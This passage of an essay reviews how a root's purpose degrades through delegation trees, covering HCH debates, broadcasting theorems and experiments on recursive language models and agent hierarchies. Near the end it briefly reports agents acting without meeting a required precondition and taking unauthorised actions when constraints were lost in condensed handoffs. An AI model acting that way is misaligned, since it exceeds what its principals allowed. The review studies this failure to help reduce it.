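Evans and colleagues proved that this is the exact threshold, and that no method can do better than chance in the limit when the left side is below 1. The error rate p must be below about 0.34 for a span of ten and below about 0.15 for a span of two. Others had settled the regular case in 1995, after two decades, and this proof extended the result to irregular trees. Evans and colleagues were surprised that a weighted majority vote has the same threshold as the best possible method.

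The last column of the table follows from a lower bound in their paper. It holds at any depth, for a span of ten.

| Chance of a flip, p | One leaf right after nine handoffs | All leaves together right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | At least 99.7% |
| 10% | 57% | At least 96% |
| 20% | 50.5% | At least 90% |
| 30% | 50.01% | At least 70% |
| 35% | Practically 50% | Falls towards 50% with depth |

Even a very deep tree does not give certainty, because its leaves share ancestors. If most of the root's ten children flip the bit, nearly everyone below inherits the mistake.

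The theorem requires every branch to carry the same message. In a question-answering tree, one branch gets a question about steel prices and another gets one about maintenance, so the root's purpose survives in this way only if each node attaches it to every subquestion. The theorem helps an observer who can compare all the leaves, but a leaf that has only its own version is still right just 57% of the time. The theorem also assumes that flips are independent. Copies of one person may misread the root's question in the same way, and if all ten children do so, comparing leaves further down recovers the misreading.

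Software can copy a note exactly, so p is zero for the text itself. The theorem is therefore most relevant where copies must reword the purpose at each level.

A tree needs layers that grow exponentially with depth to preserve the root's bit, because each node receives input from only one parent. *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* (2018) studies networks in which each node combines inputs from several nodes in the layer above. If the noise is low enough, some of these networks can preserve the root's bit with layers that grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the depth.

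For example, suppose each node receives the message from three randomly chosen nodes in a very wide layer above and adopts the majority version. At p = 0.1, the share of nodes that are wrong settles at about 6% however many layers there are, compared with 43% after nine handoffs along a single path. Dual hierarchies that compare messages at every level have the same advantage. The limitation is also the same, since all three senders must be passing on the same message.

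### If the root asks the wrong question

All of these channels carry the root's words, which may not express what the person at the root wants. Arguing with a commenter named Joe in an online discussion of HCH, Wentworth held that if the top question fails to convey this, nothing below can correct it, because only the person at the top knows what the question should have been.

Joe replied that the root could pass a hard question down unaltered instead of splitting it straight away. The question would go to something like a scientific community, where many teams try different approaches while others criticise, summarise and compare their work. Copies could ask about ambiguities at every step and follow pointers to the context. Since labour is free in HCH, Joe thought it could spend more than 99% of its time making the answer robust.

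This would keep a bad first split from ruining everything, but it would not fix a badly worded question, since all the teams would start from the same words. Ten teams asked to compare "total cost" might use ten different methods and all leave out the shopkeepers.

Wentworth similarly argued that once someone has put a problem into English, the words are already a stand-in for what that person wants. Managers often explain a whole problem to their staff without dividing it up, and the staff still solve the wrong one. Wentworth described this as a constant difficulty in software engineering.

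Wentworth is right that the wording is a bottleneck, but it can sometimes be corrected. In strong HCH, the root can still answer questions while the tree works. A team that sees two readings can ask which one the root meant, and if teams return answers to different questions, the disagreement shows that the wording was unclear. A misreading is harder to catch when every copy takes the usual reading and nobody thinks to ask.

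Even then, the root may notice the mistake if the answer states how the team understood the question. Someone who cares about shopkeepers would notice it from "We compared construction and running costs in money" but not from "A is more expensive". If the root has not yet realised that it cares about shopkeepers, a draft answer might prompt the thought, but the root can't rely on any message from below to do so.

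Wentworth then objected that HCH includes such precautions only if the person inside it decides to take them and knows how to make them useful. If the reply to every problem is that the people can do something about it, the scheme depends on a long list of things that nobody has written down. Copies asked to draw up the list would face the same difficulty one level down.

Joe accepted that the list exists and said it is the reason for having people in the system at all. Joe imagined a hand-picked team with good tools at each node, and was fairly confident that such a team, with access to its own HCH, could find suitable precautions within a couple of weeks. Wentworth asked how the team would know it had succeeded. If the tree overlooks an important question and the team doesn't know that question either, the answer looks complete.

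This is Wentworth's best argument, and it applies to every kind of review, because nobody can measure q directly for faults that nobody knows to look for. The team could still test the tree on old problems in which an overlooked consideration later came to light, withholding the discovery and counting how often the tree raises that consideration. The results would give some evidence about new problems, but no guarantee.

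Wentworth also granted that a person thinking alone has the same limitation. The useful question is therefore whether a tree misses anything the same person would have thought to ask with enough time. Joe saw no strong reason to expect a careful HCH to give a wrong answer instead of admitting its limits. But HCH can admit a limit only if it notices it, and whether it would notice is in dispute.

The two agreed more about systems that people could train in practice. Joe argued that extra care would multiply the human work in training only by a constant, because the training never runs the whole tree. But Joe also conceded that iterated amplification would not have the resources for such elaborate communities of teams, which makes it harder to argue for. A trained model would have to learn its caution from much smaller groups of copies than those Joe relied on.

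## Measured accuracy at different depths

Experiments that split work among many workers rarely go beyond three handoffs, so they cannot show how accuracy changes with depth in a ten-level tree. A review by He of how errors spread through teams of AI agents found no earlier study that gave a law relating results to depth. A few experiments compare several depths, and the rest give some idea of what goes wrong.

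### Ten minutes per programmer

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes a late 2018 experiment in which a team that included Ought researchers had programmers solve problems in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that also require some programming. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and start on the code. A new player, who had seen none of this work, then took over the notes and code.

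The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, or about seven turns per problem, so many of the relays ended before they had much chance of success. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players.

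The longest relay passed through 41 people and took nearly seven hours. One wrong line of code was still there when the last player finished, because ten minutes was too short to both understand the program and find the fault. An error can therefore survive dozens of handoffs among people who are free to correct it, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

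### Arguments judged one step at a time

Ought (2020) compared three depths in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, then wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and an argument for that claim. Judges who had not read the review then decided whether to believe the claim.

At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations supporting it and quotations that another expert had picked to rebut it. At depth 2, the claim was supported by subclaims with their own quotations, and each judgement covered only one step of the argument. The system accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid.

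The system classified 55% of claims correctly at depth 0, 65% at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2. The last two figures differ by about two claims in fifty, and Ought said that the results do not show whether accuracy differs between those depths.

A rule that requires every step to pass should reject more true claims as arguments get longer, and the arguments at depth 2 had about four steps each. But Ought chose the pass mark for each depth after seeing the data, and the best mark at depth 2 was much more lenient. Three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55% at that depth. The experiment therefore can't show how errors build up from step to step.

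One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were older, but no short quotation did. The judges could answer sensibly and still be wrong because splitting up the review had removed the context they needed.

### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels through a tree. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary remained. Most trees had three handoffs. Each node's only task was to summarise, so the experiment tested only how well information passes back up the tree.

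The researchers used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but its average score was well below that of summaries written by people.

Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the model's work on any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating at each level. Their grading method supports that explanation. People who graded the final summary compared it with the book, but those who graded a single step compared the output only with the text the model had received, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could score well.

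In *Pride and Prejudice*, for instance, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only a short passage, and its output described a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor to appear in any chapter's summary.

In another test, a separate model answered questions about stories using only the summaries. Its answers scored 18.5 for overlap with the correct answers when it read the final summary, and 21.0 when it read the summaries one level below. The lower-level summaries were longer, so they would contain more answers even if the last step introduced no mistakes.

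Wu and colleagues thought it might help to let graders consult the original text, but their models could not read enough at once. *SPD-RAG*, a 2026 paper on answering questions from many documents, reports that Ou and Lapata later worked on the same problem, found that merging summaries can amplify invented statements, and proposed replacing the intermediate summaries with relevant passages from the source.

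### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) provides the most direct recent comparison of depths. It describes a system that can call itself and stores a long text outside the model's context. The model writes code to search or split the text, and the code can call a model on any piece.

At a maximum depth of 0, the model can run code but cannot call another model. At 1, it can call models that answer directly. At 2, those models can run code and make calls of their own, and so on. Zhang and colleagues tested four tasks: questions about computer code, research across 1,000 documents, a counting task called OOLONG that requires using almost every entry in a list, and a harder version that requires comparing almost every pair of entries.

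| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, research | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, counting | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| **GPT-5, average** | 56.5 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, research | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
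| Qwen3-Coder, counting | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| **Qwen3-Coder, average** | 43.2 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 41.5 |

GPT-5 improved with depth, most of all on the task that required the most comparisons. This is consistent with the proof by Yang and colleagues that deep recursion extends what a model can compute, although three levels is far shallower than the recursion in the proof.

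Qwen3-Coder did slightly worse on average, but its scores on individual tasks changed much more. It lost 22 points on code and gained about as many on research. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since the counting task had only 50 questions and the pairs task had 20.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's decline to syntax errors. The model often wrote code that would not run, and when the models it called could also write code, they had the same problem. The explanation is plausible, but they counted syntax errors only at depth 1, where Qwen3-Coder made many more than GPT-5, so they did not show that the number rose at depths 2 and 3.

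The GPT-5 system also used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its calls, so it was not a tree of identical copies. The Qwen3-Coder system came closer to one.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on similar tasks. Calling further models helped Qwen3-Coder, but GPT-5 did better without these calls in most cases. The paper suggests that a model already good at reading long texts may gain nothing from splitting them. The effect of depth seems to depend heavily on details of the system.

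Accuracy also depends on how a system splits the problem. On a set of long reasoning problems, the later model GPT-5.2 solved 39% alone and 51% when it could make calls at depth 1. The results again varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 37% to 93% on chess problems but fell from 26% to 6% on mathematics. Hints on how to split the problems raised accuracy to 66% overall and 32% on mathematics. The depth was the same with and without hints, so a poor split had caused much of the loss in mathematics.

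### A second look at depth 2

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) ran the same software with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One task was to find a phrase or number hidden in a long text, and the other was OOLONG. Wang compared the plain model, which reads the whole text itself, with recursion at depths 1 and 2.

| Model and task | Plain model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
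| DeepSeek, finding | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi, finding | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, counting | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi, counting | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

DeepSeek's score of zero is misleading because the plain model had found the answers but gave them in long explanations instead of the required format. The jump to 42% may therefore mostly reflect better formatting.

DeepSeek's scores on the finding task look most like Williamson's curve, which would give 100%, 84% and 71% with a fidelity of 0.84 at each step. But a straight line fits just as well, and each score comes from one run of 20 questions, so the scores at depths 1 and 2 differ by only three questions.

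Recursion also made the system much slower. DeepSeek averaged 3.6 seconds on the finding task as a plain model, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. Kimi took up to 546 seconds per question at depth 2.

Wang describes three kinds of failure, with examples but no counts:

- **Losing the text.** Asked which "magic numbers" the text mentioned, DeepSeek at depth 2 listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Physicists call these magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable, but the answer had nothing to do with the text.
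- **Returning the wrong thing.** Kimi sent back a piece of code that would have printed the answer, instead of the answer itself.
- **Checking without end.** DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes on whether one label was more common than another, and wrote out every step instead of giving a short reply.

A model might well give the physics answer if it received the phrase "magic numbers" without the text. This fits the idea that identical copies drift towards what they would have expected anyway, although one example is weak evidence. The other two failures are failures to follow a format. Training could probably fix them without making the model better at understanding a parent's purpose.

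### Deeper nesting inside one task

Researchers have also studied how well models handle nested problems, such as brackets within brackets. These problems involve no delegation, but researchers can control their depth exactly.

In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, Zhiyuan He (2026; not the He who modelled summaries in trees of agents) trained small models on logical expressions nested up to five levels deep and tested them on expressions nested up to twelve. Among expressions with the same number of operations, accuracy fell steeply as nesting deepened, with an average correlation of −0.92. Length mattered much less when depth was held constant, with a correlation of −0.21. Each correlation with depth uses only three or four depths, but the comparison separates the effect of depth from that of the amount of work, which the studies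 of agents do not do.

Zhiyuan He then built a system that solves an expression from the inside out. One model finds the parts that are ready to evaluate, another replaces them with their values, and the process repeats, removing a level each time. At depth 12, this system was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 51.8% for a model that answered in one go and 50% for guessing.

Accuracy fell more gradually than a strongly exponential curve. Zhiyuan He suggests that errors at different steps are correlated, so their losses overlap instead of multiplying. However, the test leaves out the main difficulty of a question-answering tree, because each round receives the whole remaining expression and nobody has to guess what it is for.

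*IFHierBench* (2026) tested larger models on instructions nested up to three levels deep within one prompt. All of them did much worse as soon as there was any nesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did best at every depth, and their lead grew as the nesting deepened.

### Trees of factual questions

Two studies use systems closer to a question-answering tree. These systems take questions that require several facts, such as where a film's director was born, and split them into simpler ones. In *Reasoning in Trees* (2026), performance rose as the maximum depth of the tree increased to three and hardly changed at four.

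The system stops splitting a question once it is simple enough, so many trees never reach the maximum depth. With a maximum depth of five, 39% of the questions in one collection needed only one level. The measured accuracy therefore does not show that a fourth handoff is harmless.

*Hi-Q* (2026) compared tree shapes on 400 questions that each needed two to five facts. Splitting in two at every step produced correct answers 98.5% of the time, and allowing wider splits made no significant difference. A flat version scored 71%, and *Hi-Q* attributes the loss to combining the facts rather than to splitting the question.

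If each handoff had a fidelity of 0.9, the trees that split in two could have scored no more than about 81%. Short factual questions with exact answers evidently pass between nodes with very little loss, much like the moves in the MAKER experiment.

### Teams of agents fighting fires

In *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026) studied teams of up to 50 simulated firefighters, drones, helicopters and bulldozers. Language models controlled every worker and manager. Each team's hierarchy came from a human expert, a language model alone, or a language model whose draft a second model criticised.

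The teams attempted 25 wildfire missions using eight language models, with 1,000 runs for each way of designing the hierarchy. Depth is the number of handoffs from the top manager to the most distant worker.

| Designer | Average depth | Managers | Variance of span | Successful runs | Runs that failed through poor allocation of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1.20 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 53.1% | 8.4% |
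| Model with critic | 1.31 | 1.60 | 5.08 | 42.2% | 21.0% |
| Model alone | 1.56 | 2.08 | 7.48 | 35.2% | 29.6% |

The deeper hierarchies did worse, but Ji and colleagues did not vary depth on its own. The model-designed hierarchies also distributed workers less evenly and sometimes contained unnecessary managers. Another language model read the logs and chose the main cause of each failure. Failures of communication or coordination accounted for only 0.7% of runs under all three designs, while failures from poor task allocation grew steadily. The cause seems to be bad organisation more than messages getting distorted on their way down.

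All three designs did far better than four existing systems, which succeeded in 7% to 14% of runs. *OrgAgent* (2026) also found that a three-layer company structure usually beat both flat teams and single agents at answering questions. But in tests by Agachan and colleagues, flat teams did slightly better than hierarchical ones, so it is still unclear whether a layer of managers helps in general.

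### What the scores imply about fidelity

When a study reports a score A at one depth and B at another that is k handoffs deeper, the implied fidelity is

α = (B / A)^(1/k).

The table applies this formula to the results above. For the logical expressions, it uses only the part of the score above chance. An accuracy of 66.7% is a third of the way from chance (50%) to a perfect score, so a third of the possible above-chance accuracy remains after twelve levels.

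| Source | Comparison | Scores | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Questions answered from summaries, one level higher | 21.0 → 18.5 | 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5 average, depth 1 to 3 | 66.8 → 71.0 | 1.03 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder average, depth 1 to 3 | 43.0 → 41.5 | 0.98 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder counting, depth 1 to 3 | 48.0 → 32.0 | 0.82 |
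| Wang | DeepSeek counting, depth 1 to 2 | 42.1 → 33.7 | 0.80 |
| Wang | Kimi counting, depth 1 to 2 | 60.0 → 55.0 | 0.92 |
| Zhiyuan He | Logical expressions, twelve levels | 100 → 33 above chance | 0.91 |
| Ji and colleagues | Firefighting, average depth 1.20 to 1.56 | 53.1 → 35.2 | 0.32 |

True fidelity cannot exceed 1, and it is hard to believe that one more layer of firefighting managers loses two thirds of what the people at the top intended. The formula treats every change in the score as loss at a handoff, but several other things also change with depth.

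Splitting a question can make each piece easier, which raises the score and hides the loss. GPT-5's figure of 1.03 could combine a fidelity of 0.9 with a larger gain from smaller questions, or almost no loss with a small gain.

Harder tasks also tend to produce deeper hierarchies. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents organised themselves without instructions. As the tasks became harder, the average depth rose from 1.22 to 1.56 and the quality of the work fell sharply. Task difficulty could therefore make deeper hierarchies look worse even if the extra layers did no harm.

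The amount of computation and the instructions also change with depth. In Zhang and colleagues' research task, GPT-5 cost an average of $0.99 per question at depth 1 and $0.51 at depth 3. The models it called only had to answer at depth 1, but also had to write code at depth 3. In most of these systems, the stated depth is a limit that many runs may never reach.

None of the figures supports a forecast for nine handoffs. Rates of 0.98 and 0.80 per handoff both come from the same kind of system, but after nine handoffs 83% would survive at the first rate and only 13% at the second. In experiments where one model repeatedly rewrites a text, the first few steps have also predicted the later ones poorly.

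### Whether the purpose survives

Most of these scores measure whether the final answer was right, so they don't show whether an error came from a node that misunderstood its parent or from one that understood and made a mistake. A few studies from 2026 come closer to separating these causes by tracking a specific requirement across a handoff.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build AI agents. In one of its systems, a coordinating agent handed the coding to an assistant. The code had to use certain field names, but the assistant had access only to the coordinator's instructions and any files already in the shared workspace. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each failed to pass on a required name that was available to them in 4 of 18 projects.

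This corresponds to a fidelity of 0.78 for one handoff, although with only 18 projects the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.94. The loss is also easy to prevent, since the coordinator had no instruction to copy the names exactly. *AppSci-Bench* used field names because they are either present or absent, and notes that most other lost context is hard to measure.

An agent can also receive a requirement without treating it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where one agent had correctly found a condition that had to be met before anyone acted, and they varied the note passed to the next agent. When the note left the condition for someone else to deal with, the condition no longer stopped the next agent in 76.7% of cases. When the note had been condensed several times, the figure was 97.2%.

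Sun and colleagues chose which kinds of note to test, so these percentages are not typical rates of loss. They do show that a fact can be passed on without its purpose, since the next agent could still read about the condition but treated it as a remark.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measures how faithfully a coordinator extracts requirements from a request. It also substitutes a perfect list of requirements to measure how much harm comes from poor extraction. The paper mentions two other findings that favour sending the original purpose down with each task. Sending constraints through a separate channel restored those that condensing had dropped, and reminding agents of the original request at every call reduced unauthorised actions.

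None of these studies measures how well the root's purpose survives at several depths of a tree, separately from the accuracy of the answers. To do so, researchers could give the root a question with an unusual meaning and ask nodes at each level what they think the root's purpose is. They would grade every answer twice, once against the question the node received and once against the root's purpose, while keeping the difficulty of the leaves' questions and the total computation the same across depths. The first grade would estimate the node error ε, and comparing the second grade with the first would estimate α.
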